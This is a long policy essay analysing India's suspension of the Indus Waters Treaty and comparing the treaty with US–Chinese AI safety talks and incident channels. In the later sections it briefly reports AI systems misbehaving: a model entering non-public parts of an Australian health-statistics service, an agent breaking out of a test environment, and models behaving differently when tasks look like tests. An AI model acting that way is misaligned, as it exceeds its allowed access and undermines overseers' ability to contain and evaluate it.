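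India is not a party to the Convention, which may matter more for procedure. The Convention normally requires three months' notice before a state suspends a treaty. Customary law probably doesn't require exactly three months, but some notice seems necessary. The International Court held that Hungary had acted too soon when it gave six days' notice, and India declared the treaty in abeyance "with immediate effect".

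### Did Pakistan break the treaty first?

Under Article 60 of the Convention, a state may suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other party commits a material breach. A material breach means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty. Pakistan has not repudiated the Indus Waters Treaty, so India has to identify an essential provision that Pakistan violated.

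India says that Pakistan refused to negotiate changes to the treaty. LiveLaw's *India's Unilateral Suspension Of Indus Waters Treaty Does Not Violate International Law* calls this the clearest breach, since the terms are almost 65 years old. The arbitrators answered that no provision obliges either government to negotiate an amendment, and that the letters between the two governments showed some willingness on Pakistan's side. The first point is enough to defeat the claim, because Article XII lets the two countries change the treaty by agreement, and either has the right to decline.

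India also complains that Pakistan blocked its dams with objections and lawsuits. The treaty gives Pakistan the right to object and to seek a ruling, and the arbitrators found that India had not accused Pakistan of abusing these procedures. Kuensel gives a narrower version of the complaint, that Pakistan breached the treaty by starting the arbitration without India's agreement. But if Pakistan applied too early, the normal remedy is for the arbitrators to decline the case. India also kept the treaty for more than eight years after that application, which makes it hard to argue that the application destroyed the treaty's purpose.

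India's most serious accusation is that Pakistan supports militants. In the treaty's preamble, the two governments fix their rights "in a spirit of goodwill and friendship", and Kuensel argues that a government that sends gunmen across the border has abandoned that spirit and so broken the treaty. The arbitrators assumed for the sake of argument that India's accusation was true and still found no material breach, because the treaty deals only with the use of the rivers.

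This seems right. A preamble helps a court interpret the duties in a treaty but does not usually create new ones, and Article XI limits this treaty to water and related matters. The Danube judgment supports the same conclusion, because the International Court held that only a breach of the treaty itself can be a ground for ending it, although breaches of other rules may justify other responses.

India made a better version of the argument in its letter of 24 April 2025, which said that insecurity caused by terrorism had "directly impeded" India's use of its rights on the rivers. If Pakistan had backed attacks on engineers at Ratle, for example, India could argue that Pakistan had interfered with something the treaty protects. But India would need to show that attacks had stopped or seriously delayed particular works. The arbitrators found no evidence of this and noted that India had built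 many plants on the Western rivers and was building more.

### Have circumstances changed enough?

Article 62 lets a state leave or suspend a treaty when circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that the state still has to perform.

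India has pointed to population growth, the need for clean energy, better dam technology, terrorism and climate change. The arbitrators held that none met the test, because each was foreseeable in 1960, was not central to the two countries' consent, or did not radically alter India's duties.

Population growth clearly does not count as an unforeseen change, since the negotiators spent years arguing about water for future farms. The governments also knew about hostility over Kashmir, because they had already fought a war there. LiveLaw argues that India's need for irrigation and power has grown many times over since 1960. That is true, but it means India now wants more than it agreed to accept, while its obligations to Pakistan have stayed the same.

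Climate change is a stronger candidate, because nobody in 1960 was planning for shrinking glaciers. But the treaty promises Pakistan no fixed volume of water, so a drier Chenab does not increase India's burden. India would have a much better case if the two countries had agreed on fixed deliveries, as the United States and Mexico did for the Colorado.

India's most sympathetic argument is that the treaty's design rules burden it more now that engineers know how to flush silt through large low gates. Hungary made a similar argument about the Danube dams, citing their falling profitability and advances in environmental knowledge, but the International Court of Justice did not think these changes had radically transformed Hungary's duties. The court has never released a state from a treaty on this ground. India can fairly complain that the law offers no way to update an old treaty when the other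 side refuses, but that is a reason to negotiate with Pakistan and does not make suspension lawful.

Pakistan also has a weak argument here. It told the court that the Indus treaty is akin to a treaty that establishes a boundary, to which Article 62 does not apply. But the Indus treaty divides water, and its Article XI says that it has no effect on territorial claims. Pakistan doesn't need this argument, since India's case fails Article 62's ordinary test.

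### Could abeyance be a lawful countermeasure?

Support for militants fits much better under the law of countermeasures. A state injured by an unlawful act may temporarily suspend one of its own duties towards the state responsible, to make that state comply with the law. The suspended duty doesn't have to come from the same treaty as the duty the other state broke. India could therefore accept that militancy has nothing to do with water law and still argue that suspending its duties under the water treaty was a legitimate response.

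To establish the first unlawful act, India would not have to prove that Pakistan ordered the Pahalgam attack. Evidence that Pakistan had trained, armed and financed the group behind it could be enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by supporting the Contra rebels in these ways, without finding that the United States controlled everything the rebels did.

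The other conditions are harder to meet. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set them out in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other to stop and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and must not harm basic human rights. The injured state must also keep taking part in any binding procedure for settling disputes between the two. India did not present abeyance as a response of this kind, and it walked out of the neutral expert's proceedings and ignored the court's.

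The arbitrators held that abeyance did not qualify. They reasoned that it would impair India's human rights obligations, prevent the two countries from resuming the treaty, and disable the procedures for settling disputes. The second reason is less convincing than the others because it does not apply equally to everything India has stopped doing. India could start sending river data again tomorrow, but it could not easily undo a dam or a diversion tunnel that broke the treaty's rules.

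India's diversion plans would probably fail the test of proportionality in any case. The International Court accepted that Czechoslovakia was responding to an unlawful act when it diverted the Danube, but ruled that it had gone too far by depriving Hungary of its fair share of the river. India would have had a serious legal argument for a smaller response if it had withheld routine monthly records for a fixed period, kept sending flood warnings and named the people it wanted Pakistan to prosecute.

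India may have avoided pleading countermeasures because it would have to concede that it owes the duty it is not performing. It would also have to prove its accusations against Pakistan.

Indian officials have mostly appealed to sovereignty. The arbitrators replied that there is "no rule allowing a State to unilaterally terminate or suspend" a treaty for that reason. States must keep the treaties they agree to, a principle called *pacta sunt servanda*, and an exception for sovereignty would let any state suspend or leave any treaty.

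The arbitrators also found that no armed conflict existed between India and Pakistan when they ruled, and that a treaty of this type would remain in force during one. The International Law Commission likewise presumes that treaties on shared rivers survive armed conflict.

### The order on Ratle

On the same day, the court ordered India to limit construction at Ratle. India may not pour concrete for the dam wall or the power intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision. If he decides in July 2027, as expected, the limits will last until about October. India must also tell the court, Lino and Pakistan about any change to its building schedule. The arbitrators granted these three measures unanimously, after amending Pakistan's proposals, and refused two others as unnecessary.

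Ziegler's report overstates the order by saying that India must halt construction of the plant. India may build the wall and intake up to the set levels and may continue with everything else, including the tunnels and the powerhouse.

The order is meant to stop India from settling the dispute by pouring the concrete before Lino rules. Under India's own schedule, most of the concreting would be finished by then, and removing a reinforced wall afterwards would be extremely difficult and expensive. To get the order, Pakistan had to show that its objections to the spillway, the intake, the height of the dam and the size of the pool were plausible, and that waiting could prejudice the final decision. It did not have to prove that Ratle breaks the rules.

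Pakistan had an easier test to meet than it would have had before the International Court of Justice. The earlier Court of Arbitration held in 2011 that the treaty requires only that an interim measure be "necessary", without the urgency and irreparable injury that the International Court looks for, according to the *Award in the Arbitration regarding the Indus Waters Kishenganga* (2013). The Court of Arbitration also discussed the principle that a state which builds during a case does so at its own risk. That principle may deter little in practice, because the state can expect judges to hesitate before ordering a dam demolished.

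Compliance with this order should be unusually easy to check because satellites can photograph the wall at Ratle as it rises, whereas Pakistan cannot measure the flow into Baglihar.

### India's answer

India rejected the award within hours. Its foreign ministry said that the World Bank had set up the "so-called" court in breach of the treaty, that the court had "no jurisdiction whatsoever to pronounce on India's sovereign decisions", and that the treaty would remain in abeyance. India considers the court's creation a "grave violation" of the treaty, Arab News reports. *New Delhi rejects Court of Arbitration award on Indus Water Treaty* (2026), from the public broadcaster's News On AIR, repeats the government's position that it has never recognised the court and will not follow its rulings.

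Some Indian lawyers give the objection slightly more credit than the arbitrators did. Rishabh Gandhi, a former judge, told Business Standard (*Indus Waters dispute tests State sovereignty against international law*, 2026) that because Lino accepted the questions about both dams, there is "some weight" to India's view that he should decide them. He added that the treaty expressly lets the court decide on its own competence.

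But India could be right that the arbitrators had no authority and still lack a valid ground for suspending the treaty. Without that authority, their award would be void, and the two countries would be back where they were on 30 August 2026, with a treaty that neither can end alone. The only ground the foreign ministry offered in its reply was sovereignty.

India could have objected, more carefully, that Pakistan began this case in 2016 over the design of two dams, and that abeyance is a different dispute, which arguably should have gone first to the commissioners and then to negotiation. Pakistan's answer is that the court cannot apply a treaty without deciding whether it is in force. That is a good answer, but it supports a finding for the purposes of this case better than a declaration about the whole treaty. India does not seem to have made the argument, perhaps because doing so would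 mean accepting the court as legitimate.

An award binds India even if it stays away, because Annexure G does not make awards conditional on both governments agreeing to how the court was formed. ThePrint, however, says that awards bind only with such agreement, and the analyst Shanthie Mariet D'Souza told Krishnan that India's absence "allows it not to recognize the tribunal's rulings".

### What a ruling can do without enforcement

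D'Souza is right that nobody can enforce the award. The treaty has no penalties. The UN Security Council may act on judgments of the International Court of Justice, but that power does not cover arbitrators' awards, and any permanent member could veto action anyway. Pakistan cannot take the matter to the International Court because India does not accept its jurisdiction over general disputes with Commonwealth countries. The court dismissed a Pakistani case for this reason in 2000, over a naval aircraft that India had shot down. Pakistan could take countermeasures, but it lies downstream and has almost no water to withhold, and trade had already stopped.

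The award could deter foreign lenders, though there is little sign that it has affected them yet. The World Bank's rules require it to make sure the other countries on a river are notified before it finances a project there, and to consider their objections. The Bank would find it very difficult to lend for Ratle or for a tunnel that takes water out of the Chenab, and other development banks would probably be just as cautious. But India hardly needs these lenders, because public companies own Ratle and India can pay for such works from its own budget and its own banks. In 1965, by contrast, the World Bank was helping to finance India's dam on the Beas. The award might still worry a foreign insurer or turbine supplier, which would add cost and delay but not stop the work.

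The damage to India's reputation is harder to measure. In 2014 India accepted an arbitration ruling that gave Bangladesh about three-quarters of a disputed area in the Bay of Bengal, and its compliance improved relations between the two countries. In 2023 it joined the Philippines in calling for adherence to the 2016 award against China over the South China Sea. China had refused to take part in that case and called the tribunal illegal, much as India does now in the Indus dispute, so India will find it awkward to repeat that call.

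The Lowy Institute's *Indus treaty verdict when water outlasts war* treats the decision at The Hague as a vindication of international rules, not a win for one side. It argues that the decision sends "a strong message" to Asia's other upstream states, including China, which shares rivers and lakes with 18 downstream countries. Those upstream states may draw the opposite lesson if India ignores the ruling and faces no visible consequences. Ayesha Siddiqa told Krishnan that India would no longer be able to justify its position to the world. She may be right, but many governments want India's trade and its help in balancing China, so they have little reason to press it over a spillway.

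The Danube case suggests that a court ruling can leave a river dispute unsettled for decades. In 1997 the International Court of Justice told Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the dispute from Czechoslovakia, to negotiate on the basis that their treaty was still in force. Almost thirty years later they have no final settlement, and Slovakia still diverts the river. The two countries have lived peacefully with this, but neither depends on the Danube as Pakistan depends on the Chenab.

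The award probably matters most for the terms on which India might return to the treaty. If the treaty has been in force throughout, India owes Pakistan every river record and inspection it has withheld since April 2025, and Pakistan can claim compensation for any harm it can prove. India would also return to the strict design and pondage rules that the same court laid down in 2025 and 2026. Before the award, the two governments could have argued about whether talks should start from the old treaty or from scratch, but Pakistan now has a unanimous ruling that they start from the old treaty.

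This could make an agreement harder to reach. India wants looser rules than those of 1960, while Pakistani leaders have told their public that the court vindicated them, so accepting less than it gave them would hurt them politically. But Pakistan now has more to trade. It could give up its claims for compensation, or accept larger gates at one dam, in return for flood data and inspections. The two governments could make this bargain in a separate agreement that does not mention the court, as they did for Salal in 1978, and India could then resume its duties without admitting that the arbitrators had any authority.

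## How do US–Chinese arrangements on AI safety compare with the treaty?

The Indus Waters Treaty gives Pakistan detailed rights that nobody can enforce against India. The United States and China have put much less in writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). By early December 2026 they had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and their leaders had twice discussed keeping humans in control of weapons. Some commentators compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The treaty, a less obvious comparison, shows what a narrow agreement between rivals looks like when both governments write down the details.

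### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, according to a history of the talks by Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and that China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. In separate summaries, the United States complained about China's misuse of AI, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry.

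In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the talks of September 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Both countries probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision.

The talks then lapsed for more than two years. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Geneva channel disappeared, along with the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. Senior officials at the National Security Council usually leave with the president they serve, so a channel that depends on them may have to start again after an election.

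Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, used the meetings before Xi's state visit to work on the incident channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

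The two governments published their agreement at the end of that visit, on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are only a few sentences long and nearly identical. They provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The American and Chinese statements differ in two ways. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026". Neither difference matters much yet. But if Washington came to use "super intelligence" only for the most advanced systems, the two governments could disagree about which incidents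 they had promised to discuss. India and Pakistan had a similar dispute over the accord they signed in Delhi in 1948.

### Did the November round take place?

It is not clear whether the dialogue met again in November. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments still had not announced a separate date for the dialogue by 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen.

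In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had raised expectations for a dialogue in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would share methods of testing AI there and create a direct channel for alerts. He also expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before their release. China's summary of the September agreement had included the channel but not the checks.

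The official Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting are much vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control. Yang and Wang's longer Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue, shared testing methods or a working alert channel. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month.

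Officials may have met without announcing it, or the leaders' conversation may have counted as the exchange, which would fit the White House's wording. Either way, neither government seems to have published any testing method or rule for the channel.

Shenzhen did produce one reported understanding. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". The second promise is much narrower, because an air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles makes many military decisions without launching a major operation.

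Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The Chinese accounts of the meeting do not mention it, although Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with it. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is firmer because both governments confirmed it in writing.

### The two arrangements side by side

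| Feature | Indus Waters Treaty | US–Chinese arrangements on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | Detailed duties, binding in law | Short statements that set no detailed duties |
| Standing body | Two permanent commissioners, who must meet every year | A dialogue with no published members or yearly schedule |
| Routine data | Daily river records, sent every month | None announced; Washington has proposed sharing testing methods |
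| Warnings | Early notice of floods and unusual releases | A planned channel for incidents, with no published threshold |
| Inspection | Regular tours, and prompt visits on request | None announced |
| Outside decider | A Neutral Expert or a Court of Arbitration | None |
| Money | Foreign aid and an Indian payment for Pakistan's new works | None announced |
| Change | Only by another ratified treaty | Whenever both governments agree |
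| Exit | Neither country may leave alone | No rules |

The incident channel most resembles the treaty's duty to warn of floods that may affect the other country. That duty is also loose, but a flood is easy to recognise, and Pakistan can measure the water when it arrives. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which AI incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

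An incident from 2026 shows how hard it is to define what a government must report. OpenAI, an American AI company, disclosed that during an internal training exercise in June, one of its models had entered parts of an Australian government health-statistics service that were not open to the public. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Under a rule like the treaty's, Washington would probably not have to warn Beijing, because nothing in China was affected. If the rule instead covered any model that gained access its developer did not intend, Washington would have to report the incident. The September texts do not specify which kind of rule the two governments want.

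Some people in China want much more precise rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides should define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Someone on the Chinese side of the negotiations told the account that there had been too little time in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The treaty's annexures set similar rules for dams, including how much notice India must give and how long Pakistan has to object.

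The AI talks' lack of a standing body may matter more than their lack of detail. After the 1965 war, the Permanent Indus Commission could go back to work because both commissioners still had their jobs and a legal duty to meet. The AI talks have moved between ministries. China's foreign ministry led its side in Geneva, but its commerce ministry announced the September session, and in October the foreign ministry referred a question about the dialogue elsewhere. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes a more hopeful Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who said the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Institutionalizing the AI talks would at least require named officials who stay in their posts when leaders change.

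The AI talks are also much less insulated from other issues than the treaty is under Article XI. The AI dialogue began inside trade negotiations, under a truce that the leaders extended by only two months in September. It is also part of a broader effort to build what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi discussed AI at the same meeting as Taiwan, tariffs and drug control. Bessent said the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use, but no published text separates the two.

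This makes the AI talks easier to disrupt, because a quarrel over tariffs could stop the officials from meeting. It also gives the officials regular attention from both leaders, which the Indus engineers rarely had. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami in mid-December for the fourth time that year. If AI officials can't agree, they can ask their leaders to trade a concession on AI for one on something else. Article XI made that kind of bargain harder for India and Pakistan.

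Washington and Beijing can also change their arrangements far more easily than India and Pakistan can change the treaty. India has spent years trying to replace the 1960 design rules, and Pakistan has been able to refuse. The US and China could rewrite the rules of the incident channel at any meeting, but they could end it just as easily. To stop carrying out the treaty, India had to announce its decision, write to Pakistan and defy a court. The Geneva channel lapsed without either government breaking a legal duty.

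The lack of outside money and of an outside expert to settle disputes seems less urgent. Pakistan could not have built its canals and dams without foreign money, but neither the US nor China needs aid to test its own models. An outside expert would have little to decide until the two governments had agreed on rules.

### What there is to measure

AI capabilities are harder to measure than a river, so the comparison works badly where an agreement depends on measurement. Pakistan measures the Chenab's flow at Merala every hour, and satellites can photograph the dam wall at Ratle. Developers can only estimate an AI system's capabilities with tests, and the results can change a great deal with how much time the model gets, which tools it can use and how many attempts it is allowed. Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test.

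Tests of AI resemble the treaty's pondage limit more than its river gauges. The pondage limit depends on India's own forecast of how a plant will run. Most of the treaty's other numbers are flows, volumes and heights that an engineer can check, but in an agreement on AI capability, almost every number would depend on assumptions the developer chose.

Governments have therefore looked for something easier to count. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. But better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, for language models, this amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of about five to 14 months.

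Suppose two countries agreed on a limit of 10²⁵ operations and progress continued at the central estimate. After two years, the computing needed for a given ability would have halved three times, so a developer could stay within the limit and build a model that would have taken eight times as much computing when the countries signed. After five years, it would be about 180 times as much. A limit that only another ratified treaty could change would soon be obsolete. By comparison, the design rules in Annexure D caused little trouble for about fourteen years and still make some sense after sixty-six.

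Requiring notice before a release has a similar problem. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements would resemble India's duty to send Pakistan a dam's design at least six months before building it, but AI companies often release several models in six months.

Another difficulty is that American AI developers are private, whereas the Indian government owns the main power companies on the Western rivers, so it can obtain their records and let Pakistani engineers in. A US promise to warn China about accidents therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies tell the federal government in time. A California law signed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, but an alert after 15 days might be useless to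 another country. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation first because federal progress may be slow. That might build some trust, but a state cannot commit the US government to warning China.

Inspecting AI systems would also reveal much more than inspecting dams on the Indus does. A Pakistani engineer who examines a spillway gate learns whether it complies with the treaty, but nothing that makes India's dam less useful. An inspector with full access to an advanced AI system might learn how to build a rival one, or copy it outright. Bessent regards the American lead in AI as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so Washington is unlikely to accept such inspections soon.

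Testing methods are probably an easier place to start. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests limited exchanges of technical information that reveals no sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder them. The Indus talks of the early 1950s are somewhat encouraging, because engineers who could not agree on each country's share still agreed on how to estimate the flow.

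### Neither country is upstream

India can hold back water that Pakistan needs, and Pakistan has almost nothing comparable to withhold. The closest parallel in AI is American control of advanced chips, which companies need in large numbers to train and run their models. According to Bessent, the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026 was still the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

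But a chip keeps working for years after it arrives, while a field needs new water every season. Rented computing is more like a river, because the supplier can cut it off at once. China can also make its own chips, whereas Pakistan cannot replace the Chenab. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own industry, though he thought that industry was many years behind. China can withhold supplies too. According to the Associated Press, it responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

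The treaty settled who would get the water before it set up routine cooperation. The AI arrangements do not address the dispute over chips, which Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* remained unresolved after the leaders met. A comparable agreement between India and Pakistan in 1954 would have provided for flood warnings but left the rivers undivided. It might still have saved lives, but the quarrel over supply could have ended it at any time.

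The US and China could hardly divide AI as the World Bank divided the rivers. India could develop the Sutlej and Pakistan the Chenab without either needing to know much about the other's farms, and Pakistan does not become less secure merely because an Indian field gets more water from the Sutlej. The US and China, however, both want the most capable AI for many of the same purposes, and each worries about falling behind.

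The United States and China are in one respect better placed to cooperate than India and Pakistan. Floods on the Western rivers come down from India, so India gains little from the warnings it sends, and Pakistan has never been able to put pressure on India by withholding warnings of its own. An AI system that escapes control or helps someone attack computer networks could cause harm in both the United States and China, wherever its developer is. Each government therefore has reason to want warnings from the other, and can expect to lose them if it sends none itself.

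## Would an AI safety arrangement that lasted without growing be worth having?

Suppose that in 2036 the United States and China still run the channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in September 2026. Officials report accidents to each other, and engineers compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. But the two governments have never agreed to limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build. The Indus Waters Treaty worked rather like this for decades after 1970, with engineers doing useful routine work while the quarrel over Kashmir continued.

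The value of such an arrangement depends on what it prevents, and on whether it makes capability limits less likely.

### What growth would mean

On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree together on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, careful labs fall behind. After an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment at OpenAI in September, they say, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for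 a time, "at a real competitive cost".

They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next, predicting them one at a time. Its perplexity is (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 4, so its average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

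Anthropic, a rival AI company, replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but also explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) why loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A lab could then obey the limit and keep building more powerful systems, much as India could enlarge a legal pool by forecasting a different pattern of demand.

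In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among models that anyone can download and that have the same perplexity, scores on a capabilities index still rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (range 35% to 75%). At that rate, two years under a fixed limit would produce roughly as much progress as one year does now. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' private models. Those companies would also put more effort into everything the limit did not cover, so the slowdown might be smaller.

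Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their post a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism is fair to the current proposal, because a threshold that each lab judges for itself would not restrain the lab much. But if someone outside the lab had to approve the safeguards first, the limit would restrain the lab even if it rose often.

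Governments would probably have to join in, since American labs are unlikely to hold back for long if Chinese ones do not. This would be a far bigger step than reporting accidents, because each government would need to check figures that the other's companies guard closely. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who published the company's perplexity scores voluntarily but admitted that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

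In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the same difficulty with weapons. They argued that arms control is rare because the monitoring needed to catch cheating can also expose a country's weaknesses. They found this problem in the great powers' arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. If they are right, AI cooperation could easily stay narrow for decades, even with goodwill on both sides.

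### What it could do without limits

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for starting with modest cooperation, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Because nobody yet knows how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, he thinks it matters more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

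The best precedent is the United States' decision in the early 1960s to share with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks did not limit the number of weapons, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for another two decades. But an unauthorised launch would have been a disaster for both countries, so sharing the design was worthwhile even if it led to nothing else.

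Talking could also reduce the pressure to race. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has none. He does not expect either government to trust the other's promises, but he thinks officials can usually tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. This is plausible, though a well-briefed delegation could describe safeguards its companies seldom use.

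Regular contact may be most useful in an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis happens. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the sharing of nuclear lock technology. American and Soviet specialists already knew each other, which made sharing easier. When the United States later considered sharing the technology with China and Pakistan, a lack of earlier contact got in the way.

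Regular contact helped the Indus commissioners resume their work after the 1965 war, but it never made either government want to settle the Kashmir dispute. Contact seems to help governments carry out a decision to cooperate more than it helps them reach one.

### Could it take the place of restraint?

An incident channel could make a dangerous AI race look responsible, because ministers could point to it when voters asked what they were doing about AI. An Indian representative once gave this kind of answer to a plea for more cooperation on the Ganges: "but, we are cooperating".

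Something like this may have happened with nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. With less fallout, the public had less reason to protest. A treaty banning all tests was not ready to sign until 1996 and has still not come into force. Defenders of the 1963 treaty can answer that a full ban was not available then, because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections.

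Sheehan gives the same answer about AI. He thinks the two countries probably cannot agree on binding rules "with real teeth" yet, so modest cooperation does not displace anything better. He also admits that it might not be enough.

This disagreement depends on how much a channel would reduce the chance of capability limits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance over ten years that somebody mistakes an AI accident for an attack and starts a war, and that a channel would halve it, removing 1 percentage point of risk. Suppose also that capability limits would remove 5 points of risk from other AI disasters. The channel then does more harm than good only if it makes limits more than 20 percentage points less likely, because 20% of 5 is 1. On these numbers, anyone who thinks limits have less than a 20% chance anyway should want the channel.

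But suppose limits would remove 20 points of risk. The channel then does net harm if it lowers the chance of limits by more than 5 points. So the people who consider unrestrained AI most dangerous have the most reason to worry that a modest arrangement will satisfy everyone. The calculation leaves out the chance that a channel makes limits more likely, for instance because reports of a frightening accident persuade both governments to accept them. Nobody seems to have good evidence on the size of either effect.

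### What rivals can share at least risk

American critics also worry that safety cooperation will strengthen China. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, has published an article arguing that a smaller American lead would make it easier for China to threaten the United States with AI. The article also accuses China of smuggling advanced chips and copying American models through "distillation attacks", which use one model's answers to train another.

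RAND shows how safety research could accidentally narrow the lead. Developers use human ratings to train a model to behave well, but the same method can train it to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can attack computer networks can also help train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

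Better safety could also encourage bolder use. RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which might let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials withheld the nuclear locks from Pakistan partly out of a similar fear, that it might then keep its weapons closer to launch. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these techniques on their own eventually, but RAND argues that even a few months' lead could matter.

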